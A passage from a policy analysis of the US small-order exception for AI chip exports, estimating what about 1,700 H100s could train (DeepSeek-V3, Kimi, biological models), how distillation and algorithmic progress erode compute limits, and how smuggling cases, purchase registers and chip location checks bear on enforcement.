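Officials could have favoured medicine by giving drug companies and hospitals a larger allowance than other buyers. One difficulty is that these organisations use the same machine for many purposes. Lilly trains models of proteins, small molecules and genomes on LillyPod, but its employees can also use it to build chatbots and office agents. *Six months in, Lilly says its supercomputer is starting to change* (Buntz, 2026) describes the company's talk of "near-infinite" AI tokens, the units of text that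 a language model processes. Roche uses its chips for factory planning and customer-facing chatbots as well as research. Despite these other uses, both companies could truthfully call their purchases drug-discovery clusters.

The more serious difficulty is that medical research can produce dangerous models. A model that helps design a vaccine has to capture how viral proteins work, and some of that knowledge could help someone make a virus more harmful.

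President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

No practical limit on the number of chips could have enforced the lower line of 10^23 operations. At 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform that many operations in under two days. The 202 H100s that an exporter could ship before it had to notify BIS in advance would take two weeks, and a single server with eight H100s would take a year. To keep buyers below the line by rationing chips, a government would have to refuse even a first server to a buyer such as a hospital.

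The 10^23 line was a rough guide. ESM3 and Evo 2 are well above it. AlphaFold 3 is below it, and since DeepMind trained that model largely on the three-dimensional structures of molecules, it might not have counted as a sequence model anyway. Compute also doesn't measure what a model has learned. EvolutionaryScale removed viral sequences from the training data for its published version of ESM3, and the Arc Institute left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants when it trained Evo 2. These choices probably affected the risk more than doubling or halving the compute would have. But someone with a model's weights can undo them by training it further on the missing data, at a small fraction of the original cost.

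BIS did not adopt the lower threshold in its own rule. Its control on model weights, published a week before the order was revoked, used a threshold of 10^26 operations for every kind of model, so a company could have exported the weights of an unpublished equivalent of Evo 2 to most countries without a licence. Officials had named biological models as one of their main worries, but the threshold they set was about 45 times the compute used for the largest model in the table above.

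A purpose test would have to separate buyers by what they intended to train, what data they would use, and who would get the result. Most biologists would honestly give the same answer, that they wanted to model proteins or DNA. BIS or another agency would need someone with a biologist's knowledge to check the training data, and would have to repeat the check whenever a laboratory started a new project.

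## DeepSeek-V3 and other models that could be trained within the limit

A limit of about 1,700 chips a year left ordinary laboratories plenty of room. Whether it was also low enough to prevent frontier training depends on what a skilled developer could do with that many chips. DeepSeek-V3 provides much of the evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this language model on 26 December 2024, less than three weeks before BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule, and had trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s.

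DeepSeek could not have used the small-order exception because its headquarters are in China. But a company in India or Poland could have, and DeepSeek had described its methods in enough detail to give such a company a head start.

### DeepSeek-V3's training run

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion weights that uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, each token passes through a few small groups of weights while the rest stay idle. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six operations per weight and token gives

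6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model that used all 671 billion weights on every token would have needed 18 times as much.

DeepSeek also published the chip time. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and the later stages took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million comes to about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster. With a full yearly allowance of H100s, it would be

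2,788,000 hours ÷ 1,700 chips ÷ 24 ≈ 68 days

The H800 needs no conversion because its peak speed matches the H100's. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the H800's memory and links are slower than the H100's, so 68 days is probably a little pessimistic.

The two sets of figures are consistent. At their 16-bit peak speed, the chips could have done about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the pretraining hours, so utilisation was about 35 per cent. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and utilisation measured against the 8-bit peak was only about 17 per cent. Using 8-bit numbers doubles a chip's rated speed, but DeepSeek got far less than twice the output expected of a well-run 16-bit cluster.

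A cluster of 2,048 H800s comes to about 32.4 million TPP by the official measure, a fifth more than the yearly allowance. An eligible buyer could have bought the equivalent in H100s by ordering 1,700 in December and the other 348 in January.

### How good V3 was in December 2024

DeepSeek compared V3 with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The scores are percentages.

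| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59.1 | 65.0 | 49.9 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 90.2 | 78.3 | 74.6 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 39.2 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0 | 50.8 | 38.8 |
| Short factual questions in English (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 28.4 | 38.2 |

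These results are impressive, but the table omits o1, the strongest model of the month, which OpenAI had released three weeks before V3. o1 was a reasoning model, meaning it worked through a problem at length before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates by combining the results of many tests, o1 scores 143, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 134, V3 133 and GPT-4o 129. The ten-point gap between o1 and V3 is larger than the later gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which was about eight points.

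V3 was therefore about as good as the best conventional models of late 2024 and clearly behind the new kind. Estimates of the gap vary widely. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's preview version of o1 had passed V3's score three and a half months earlier, in September. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, judged that V3 matched GPT-4o, which was seven months old. A chart titled *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses another index and puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, which was released 9.8 months before V3. V3 was much better at mathematics than at recalling facts, so its rank depends heavily on which tests an index includes.

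DeepSeek-V3 surprised people at the time because it took so little computing to train. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. He quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said a model this capable was supposed to need a cluster of about 16,000 chips. Training Llama on 1,700 chips would have taken about two years, so an official who judged by Llama could reasonably have thought the small-order exception was harmless.

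### What the yearly allowance could train

At 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation, a full allowance of H100s running for a year performs

1,700 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about six times V3's compute and equal to Epoch's estimate for the original GPT-4, the best model in the world in March 2023. A more typical 90-day run would give 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

These chips would need four years and nine months to reach 10^26 operations, BIS's threshold for model weights, but the time would be shorter if the buyer ordered more chips each year. A buyer that took its full allowance every January and kept every chip busy on one run would reach the threshold after about two years and seven months. If it waited until it had three allowances, or 5,100 chips, before starting, the run itself would take 19 months. Either plan would be odd in a field that moves this fast. Several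 buyers could cut the time further by pooling their chips.

The exception did keep an honest buyer acting alone away from 10^26 FLOP, but this matters less than it seems because compute is a loose guide to ability. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's updated V3, released the following month, took 3.3 × 10^24, less than a hundredth as much, yet the two models' scores on the index are almost the same, at 138 and 137. GPT-4.5 may have strengths that the index doesn't capture, but a line at 10^26 would put the two models on opposite sides by a wide margin.

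### Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek published V3's weights for anyone to download. Developers of such open-weight models often also disclose the model's size and the amount of training data, so outsiders can estimate the training compute. The table uses Epoch's estimates and scores, and the training times again assume 16-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,700 H100s | Score | Best closed model then |
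|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 months | 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 57 days | 133 | o1, 143 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 60 days | 140 | o1, 143 |
| Kimi K2, updated version | September 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 52 days | 141 | GPT-5, 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 72 days | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro, 153 |
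| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 100 days | 148 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154 |

The Kimi models come from Moonshot, another Chinese company. The estimate for the first is easy to reproduce because *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2.5 used about three quarters more compute than DeepSeek-V3 and scored 15 points higher. A full allowance of chips could have trained each model after Llama in the table in less than four months. Kimi K2.5 was still slightly behind the frontier, as GPT-5 had achieved a higher score in August 2025, less than six months earlier.

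DeepSeek's next large model needed more compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version with 49 billion active weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens. Pretraining it takes 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five and a half months on 1,700 H100s. DeepSeek estimates that the model trails the frontier by three to six months in reasoning.

The best open-weight models since then may need more compute than a single allowance provides. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 104 billion active weights according to NVIDIA (2026). If we assume that Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4, pretraining alone required about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take 1,700 H100s a full year. Those chips could finish pretraining in six months only if Moonshot used fewer than half as many tokens.

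Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By that method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime.

Other measurements put open models further behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, or six if catching up requires an open model to score strictly higher than the closed one. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten on tests with secret ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably more accurate for general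 use. Companies also hold back some of their strongest models, which none of these methods can count. Still, even a ten-month lag is short by the standards of export control.

### Why the same chips train better models each year

Some of the improvement comes from better designs and training methods, such as V3's mixture of experts and V4's way of handling long texts. At a length of a million tokens, V4 needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that V3.2 did, although it has more active weights. A shortage of computing power may have encouraged this kind of work. Fortune (2026) reports that Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said being unable to "simply scale up compute" had pushed the company towards fundamental research and efficiency.

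Reinforcement learning after pretraining has brought some of the largest gains for the least compute. For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek has the model attempt many problems, and software checks the answers against a known solution or runs the code. Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. DeepSeek-R1 is V3's base model with much more of this training. By Epoch's figures, R1 took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP (6 per cent) more than V3 and scored seven points higher.

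Reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently because the model spends most of the time writing out attempts. At 10 per cent utilisation, the extra training for R1 would take 1,700 H100s about two weeks. That is still very little computation for an improvement that brought DeepSeek within three points of o1.

A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this for V3, using an early R1-type model as the teacher. To measure the effect, the company trained its older V2.5 model with and without the teacher's answers. With them, the model's score rose from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent on MATH-500 and from 31.1 to 37.4 on a programming test, while its answers to the mathematics problems became about twice as long.

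Distillation needs so little computing that no practical limit on chips could prevent it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For a student model with 32 billion weights, that is

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

A single server with eight H100s could do this in about three days, not counting the time R1 takes to generate the text. DeepSeek published a student model of this size, built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. Alibaba had used about as much compute to train the underlying model as DeepSeek used for V3, but it had published the weights, so nobody needed to repeat that training.

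The student was nearly ten points worse than R1 on graduate-level science, and the gap was much larger for smaller students. Across a wide range of abilities, Epoch guesses that distillation cuts the compute a developer needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. It also stresses that a distilled model still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well on varied tasks. The owner of a closed model can also refuse to sell access, although Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs anyway.

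### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same ability. A 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which many later papers rely on, puts the reduction at about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold, but its estimates range from no reduction to fiftyfold depending on the assumptions. Its central estimate is ninefold when only the most efficient models are included.

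*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes that algorithms improve at a single rate. In its experiments with very small models, all the innovations tested combined to cut the computing needed for training about eightfold, while an earlier estimate for a decade of progress was 22,000-fold. The paper attributes the gap to the biggest advances, which it finds reduce computing needs by more as training runs grow. At the scale of 2023's large models, the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for 72 per cent of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data.

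If that is right, progress comes in jumps and favours whoever has the most chips. That would support limiting quantity in general, but it would support this particular limit less. The paper's small experiments used around 10^15 or 10^16 operations, and a full allowance of H100s performs 10^16 in well under a second. A buyer with 1,700 chips can train at the larger scale, as V3 demonstrated.

The disagreement affects how quickly the exception would have loosened, but not whether it would have. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, then after about 17 months a buyer could train an equally capable model by running 1,700 H100s for a year. If it falls sixfold, the wait would be ten months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same argument about inspections. In its example, if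 a model takes 10,000 H100s to train in 2022, about 1,000 are enough two years later, so inspectors who want to detect models with that ability have to monitor ever smaller clusters or include small ones from the start.

### Absolute and relative lines

"Frontier" has two easily confused meanings. In the relative sense, a frontier model is one of the best in existence, so the standard rises every year. In the absolute sense, it is a model that reaches a fixed threshold chosen by officials, either an amount of compute or a particular ability, such as giving a novice useful help with a weapon. BIS used the relative sense when it set the allocations for trusted data-centre operators a generation behind the leaders. The small-order exception was a fixed quantity, which BIS justified by comparing it with the needs of the most advanced models.

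By the relative standard, a fixed quantity becomes stricter over time. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year and efficiency also improves threefold, the leaders gain a factor of 15 each year, while a buyer with a fixed number of chips gains only the factor of three. The buyer's lag is then

lag in years = ln(frontier compute ÷ buyer's compute) ÷ ln 15

A year-long run on 1,700 H100s lags the estimate for GPT-6 Astra by about 17 months, and the lag would grow by seven months each year.

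Real developers have done better than the formula predicts. It puts DeepSeek-V4 about 17 months behind if Grok 4, with its 5 × 10^26 FLOP, represents the frontier, while DeepSeek's own estimate is three to six months. The company's choice of tests may make the gap look smaller than it is. But Grok 4 was not the best model for its compute, and followers can copy methods and distil outputs, whereas the formula assumes that all developers have the same methods at the same time and learn nothing from competitors' models.

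A fixed limit becomes looser over time by the absolute standard. A government that wanted to hold back a dangerous ability would have to lower the limit every year, and would soon be restricting the hospitals it meant to exempt.

Replacing the fixed quantity with one tied to the frontier would not help with this. If the best models pass a danger point in January and the rule keeps small buyers six months behind, those buyers pass it in July with the government's permission. Computer security provides an example in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that is not at the frontier in the relative sense. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, identifies it as the strongest open-weight model for security work. An October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how the model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working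 attacks before users had received the update.

It is uncertain whether 1,700 chips could have trained GLM-5.3. Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took an estimated 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 76 days on a full allowance, and GLM-5.3 probably took more.

### The computing behind the final run

The best defence of the limit is that a training run is only the last step in making a model. DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, excludes all earlier research and the trial runs the company used to choose a design. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in November 2024 that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation. That would be 24 times the cluster that trained V3 and about 29 yearly allowances. The generation includes the much slower H20, so the total in TPP may be much lower, but DeepSeek was clearly not a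 small buyer.

Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all the computing that three companies bought for research and development.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates have wide margins of error, and they are shares of spending rather than of operations. Chips sit idle more often in experiments than in a final run, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. Spending is still more useful for counting chips, because a buyer's chips are tied up even when they are idle.

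These shares imply that V3 took 12 to 29 million chip-hours in total. On 1,700 H100s, that one model would take ten months to two years, instead of 68 days. Renting 1,700 chips for a year at DeepSeek's assumed price would cost about $30 million. MiniMax spent nearly five times that amount on research computing, Z.ai about seven times, and OpenAI almost 170 times. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai was at the frontier.

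A company also needs chips to run its models for customers. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, up from 386,000 a year earlier, and used about half for research and half for serving users. A small-order allowance of 1,700 chips is a thousandth of that total. A start-up that trained a good model on those chips and found paying customers would soon have to choose between using the chips to serve them and using the chips to train its next model.

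DeepSeek's efficiency also did not reduce the leading developers' demand for chips. SemiAnalysis rejected the idea, popular in early 2025, that V3 and R1 had made large clusters unnecessary, because companies that already had the chips could adopt the same methods and train something better. Epoch AI similarly argues in its essay on competition that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably cannot make up the difference, since good ideas spread in both directions and the leaders can run more experiments.

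All this is persuasive about commercial competition, and BIS could be confident that nobody would build a rival to OpenAI on a yearly allowance of 1,700 chips. It is less persuasive about a buyer who wants a single capable model and is content to be a year behind. That buyer doesn't need to serve a billion users, and it doesn't need to find out for itself which designs work, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have published theirs. Denain and Wu suggest that followers should be able to skip much of the experimentation, but their evidence is mixed. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits the idea, Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle it.

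A buyer with limited ambitions can also avoid most of the training by using V3's published weights. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold them in 8-bit numbers. This setup would do for a small group, though it would be an inefficient way to serve the public. Fine-tuning the model on specialist data takes far fewer chips than pretraining. Any limit generous enough for a university department allows both uses, so chip controls can do little about abilities that a published model already has.

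The exception therefore excluded less than the phrase "well below" in BIS's justification suggests. It ruled out a training run as large as the biggest of 2025 or 2026, and it left too little computing to stay at the frontier for more than one model. But in early 2025 a competent team could have used a single year's allowance to train a model as good as the best conventional ones of the previous few months. A limit of about 1,700 chips was safe if the main worry was losing the lead to a new competitor, but from the day BIS announced it, it offered little protection against what a hostile group could do with a good model.

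## Many small purchases that add up to a large one

Under the small-order exception, a single honest buyer could get far fewer chips than the largest training runs needed. But BIS limited each buyer separately, so a developer that wanted more chips could have arranged for other companies to order them, or joined with other buyers to train one model. The exception worked only if officials could tell whether buyers were separate and the buyers did not pool their chips.

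### How many buyers make a large cluster

The number of buyers needed to assemble a cluster is its size divided by the yearly limit of 1,699 H100s. The table also includes a limit of 500, which the Trump administration reportedly considered in 2025. The prices are based on Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. The times assume 16-bit training at 40 per cent utilisation, with all the chips in one place.

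| Cluster | Cost of the chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Buyers at 1,699 chips each | Buyers at 500 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | $470 million | 146 days | 12 | 40 |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.4 billion | 29 days | 59 | 200 |

BIS apparently thought a frontier run needed about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, so 59 buyers ordering their full allowance could together have acquired a frontier cluster within a year. The middle group had roughly 120 countries, so that is about one buyer for every two countries. Thirty buyers would have been enough if each had ordered its full allowance in December and again in January. None of these orders would have counted against a country's allocation, so officials would not have seen any national total rise.

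Transferring the chips to one developer afterwards would have been illegal without further permission, even within one country. Otherwise, the developer would have had to smuggle the chips, or leave them where they were and train across many sites.

### Chips that reached China through intermediaries

Nobody knows exactly how many chips are smuggled. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If they were all H100s, the median would equal about 82 yearly allowances and the low end about six. The range is too wide to show whether controls are getting better or worse, but even the low end is several times the number of chips in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3.

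Court cases give firmer numbers for single schemes. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The table below converts the size of four cases into yearly allowances, using TPP where the number of chips is known and Anthropic's price where it isn't. The price-based figures are probably too high, because a server costs more than the chips inside it.

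| Case | Quantity | Yearly allowances | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s | 4 | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Florida | 400 A100s | 0.07 | Charges announced November 2025 |
| New York | More than about $2.5 billion of servers | 62 | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, two fugitives |
| Singapore | $390 million of servers | 10 | Charges, February 2025 to July 2026 |

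The Texas case is the best established. Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty. The total covers both completed and attempted exports between October 2024 and May 2025.

Prosecutors in New York charged two former officials of an American server maker in March 2026. They added a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, in December, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Prosecutors say the scheme was meant to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers. A broker pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to break export control law, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). One of the former officials, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges and is awaiting trial. The other former official and Shao are still at large.

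The Singapore case is about what buyers allegedly told sellers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) accuses three officers of the Aperia group of telling Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. A fourth man allegedly told Super Micro that his company would hold the servers and lease them out. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors had alleged a scheme to transfer servers to DeepSeek, but the police statement does not name a destination.

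Anthropic also cited a South Korean company that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China over three years. The chips averaged about $226 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so they are very unlikely to have been chips for training large models. The case is evidence that smugglers use third countries, but it is little help in estimating how much AI computing power reaches China.

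Three of the four schemes in the table were too big for one small-order allowance. They took place when an exporter needed no licence to send chips to Singapore or Malaysia, so smugglers had no reason to keep their orders small. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for orders of that size, giving smugglers a reason to split them. The Florida shipments, at about two million TPP, were below even the level at which an exporter had to notify BIS in advance.

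### What is established about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over two years, according to press reports cited in Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). At Anthropic's price, that is about 120 yearly allowances.

The joint statement from Commerce and Justice gives the official account of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) had relayed a New York Times report of a less orderly process. The two departments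 said they wanted to correct inaccurate reporting but did not specify which reports.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when they bought servers. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. In February 2026, the police concluded that there was too little evidence that the former chief executive had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, and they issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

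In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence even for ordinary American goods. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS does not say in the rule that a diversion took place.

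In the indictment of 8 December, prosecutors allege that Shao financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, and that the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that Megaspeed was the real buyer in one order of more than 1,000 servers, which would hold over 8,000 chips at the usual eight per server. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and that it has hired an American law firm to inventory all its chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that Nvidia had not found evidence of diversion by Megaspeed.

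There is an official finding of risk and a detailed allegation, but no court has found that Megaspeed's chips went to China. An inventory of the data centres could settle much of the question by showing whether the $4.8 billion worth of chips are there.

Megaspeed's purchases are poor evidence against the small-order exception because they were large enough that they would have required a licence under the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The list of seven companies around it is more relevant. One of them, Speedmatrix, is a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), and an exporter could not have guessed that from the name. The rule would have made the two companies share one allowance, but that limit could have been enforced only if somebody had noticed the connection.

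### Cutting the limit to 500 chips

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supported the AI Diffusion Rule and wanted BIS to make it stricter. In its submission of 29 April 2025, it asked officials to "closely examine and reduce" the small-order limit for the middle group. Anthropic accepted that the exception served legitimate commerce, but worried that any buyer could place a $40 million order without review and without it counting against a country's allocation, while Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. It also cited reports that several smuggling operations regularly made deals worth more than $100 million.

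Anthropic did not propose a figure. It wanted the End-User Review Committee, the group of departments that decides who goes on the Entity List, to choose one by weighing smuggling against the needs of trade. It also described the limit as applying to each order, although BIS had applied it to a buyer's total purchases over a year. A per-order limit would have been much weaker, because a buyer could have placed more orders.

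Around the same time, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a cutoff of 500 H100s instead of about 1,700. The report relied on an unnamed source, and the administration never published the plan. Two weeks later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Under the lower limit, a smuggler who wanted 20,000 chips would have needed 40 false buyers instead of 12. Even if each extra company cost $100,000 to set up and run, the 28 more would have added only $2.8 million to a purchase of $470 million.

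The better argument for the cut is that more companies mean more chances of getting caught. Suppose officials have a 5 per cent chance of detecting each false buyer, independently of the others. The probability that all of them escape is

0.95^12 ≈ 54 per cent for 12 buyers

0.95^40 ≈ 13 per cent for 40 buyers

The lower limit helps a great deal if officials can use the discovery of one buyer to find the others, which the 2025 rule did little to help them do. Otherwise, the smuggler loses about 5 per cent of the chips under either limit, and the lower one achieves almost nothing.

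The cut would not have affected most university groups, which use a handful of chips. It would have affected buyers like the operator of Denmark's Gefion, if Denmark had been in the middle group. Nobody has published how many honest buyers order between 500 and 1,700 chips a year, which would be the most useful figure for choosing between the two limits.

The limit would have been stricter for newer chips than it looks when counted in H100s. In TPP, 500 H100s equal about 132 GB300s, so a hospital could have bought one standard rack of 72 without a licence, but not two. They equal only about 56 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, so by 2026 even a single 72-chip rack would have needed a licence.

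Each buyer above the new limit would also have had to apply to BIS and use up part of its country's allocation. BIS had little capacity to spare. Fist and Grunewald noted in an earlier CNAS paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), that one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Anthropic recognised the problem and asked for more money for the bureau in the same submission. Without that money, BIS would have had to move staff from looking for false buyers to processing legitimate applications under the lower limit.

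A lower limit would not have kept capable models out of reach either. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 500 H100s would take about 232 days, and training the larger version of Evo 2 would take about 129. On balance, a lower limit was a reasonable second step, once officials had a way to add up purchases across sellers and companies. On its own, it would have burdened honest medium-sized buyers while hindering smugglers only slightly.

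### A shared register of purchases

A register of deliveries would remove the need to rely on the buyer's word about what other sellers had shipped. Before shipping, each seller would tell BIS the buyer, its ultimate parent and the number of chips. BIS would say only whether the order was within the limit, so competing sellers would not have to see one another's sales.

This would catch an honest buyer's mistakes and a dishonest buyer who orders from five sellers under one name. It could also show patterns that no single seller can see, such as a dozen new companies in one city that each order just under the limit. BIS would have to require reports from sellers abroad, too.

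Hidden ownership is harder to deal with. Koren and Spicher's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* describes a company on the Entity List, Tenco, that took apparently unrelated new names in 2022 and 2024, so BIS had to keep amending its entry. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to any company at least half owned by listed companies, which added an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. After China retaliated, the Commerce Department suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. A register of small orders would need the same information about owners, and buyers with something to hide would have the same reasons to withhold it.

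Fist and Grunewald proposed combining a register of chips with random inspections, which would not need to cover every chip. If a buyer has 1,700 registered chips and has passed a tenth of them on to someone else, an inspector who asks to see 30 chosen at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96). The inspector would still have to travel to the site.

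### Checking where the chips are

A chip can also help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

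A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network can delay a message even from a nearby chip. The method also locates a chip only to within hundreds of kilometres. It could show that a Malaysian buyer's chips had left for China, but not that 12 buyers had moved theirs into one building in Johor, or who was using them.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check whether exported AI chips have gone to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and timed signals as the options. As introduced, the bill would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of each chip's location and current user, which is close to a register.

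Of these options, an attestation would add little to the certificate that buyers had to sign under the small-order exception, because it is only the company's own statement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version allows "periodic" audits, and Rehman objects that owners can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice. The objection is right, and for the same reason the sampling calculation above works only if the inspector chooses the date as well as the chips. The March version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

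The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Even if the signals work, someone has to decide what happens when a chip in a hospital stops responding because of a firewall.

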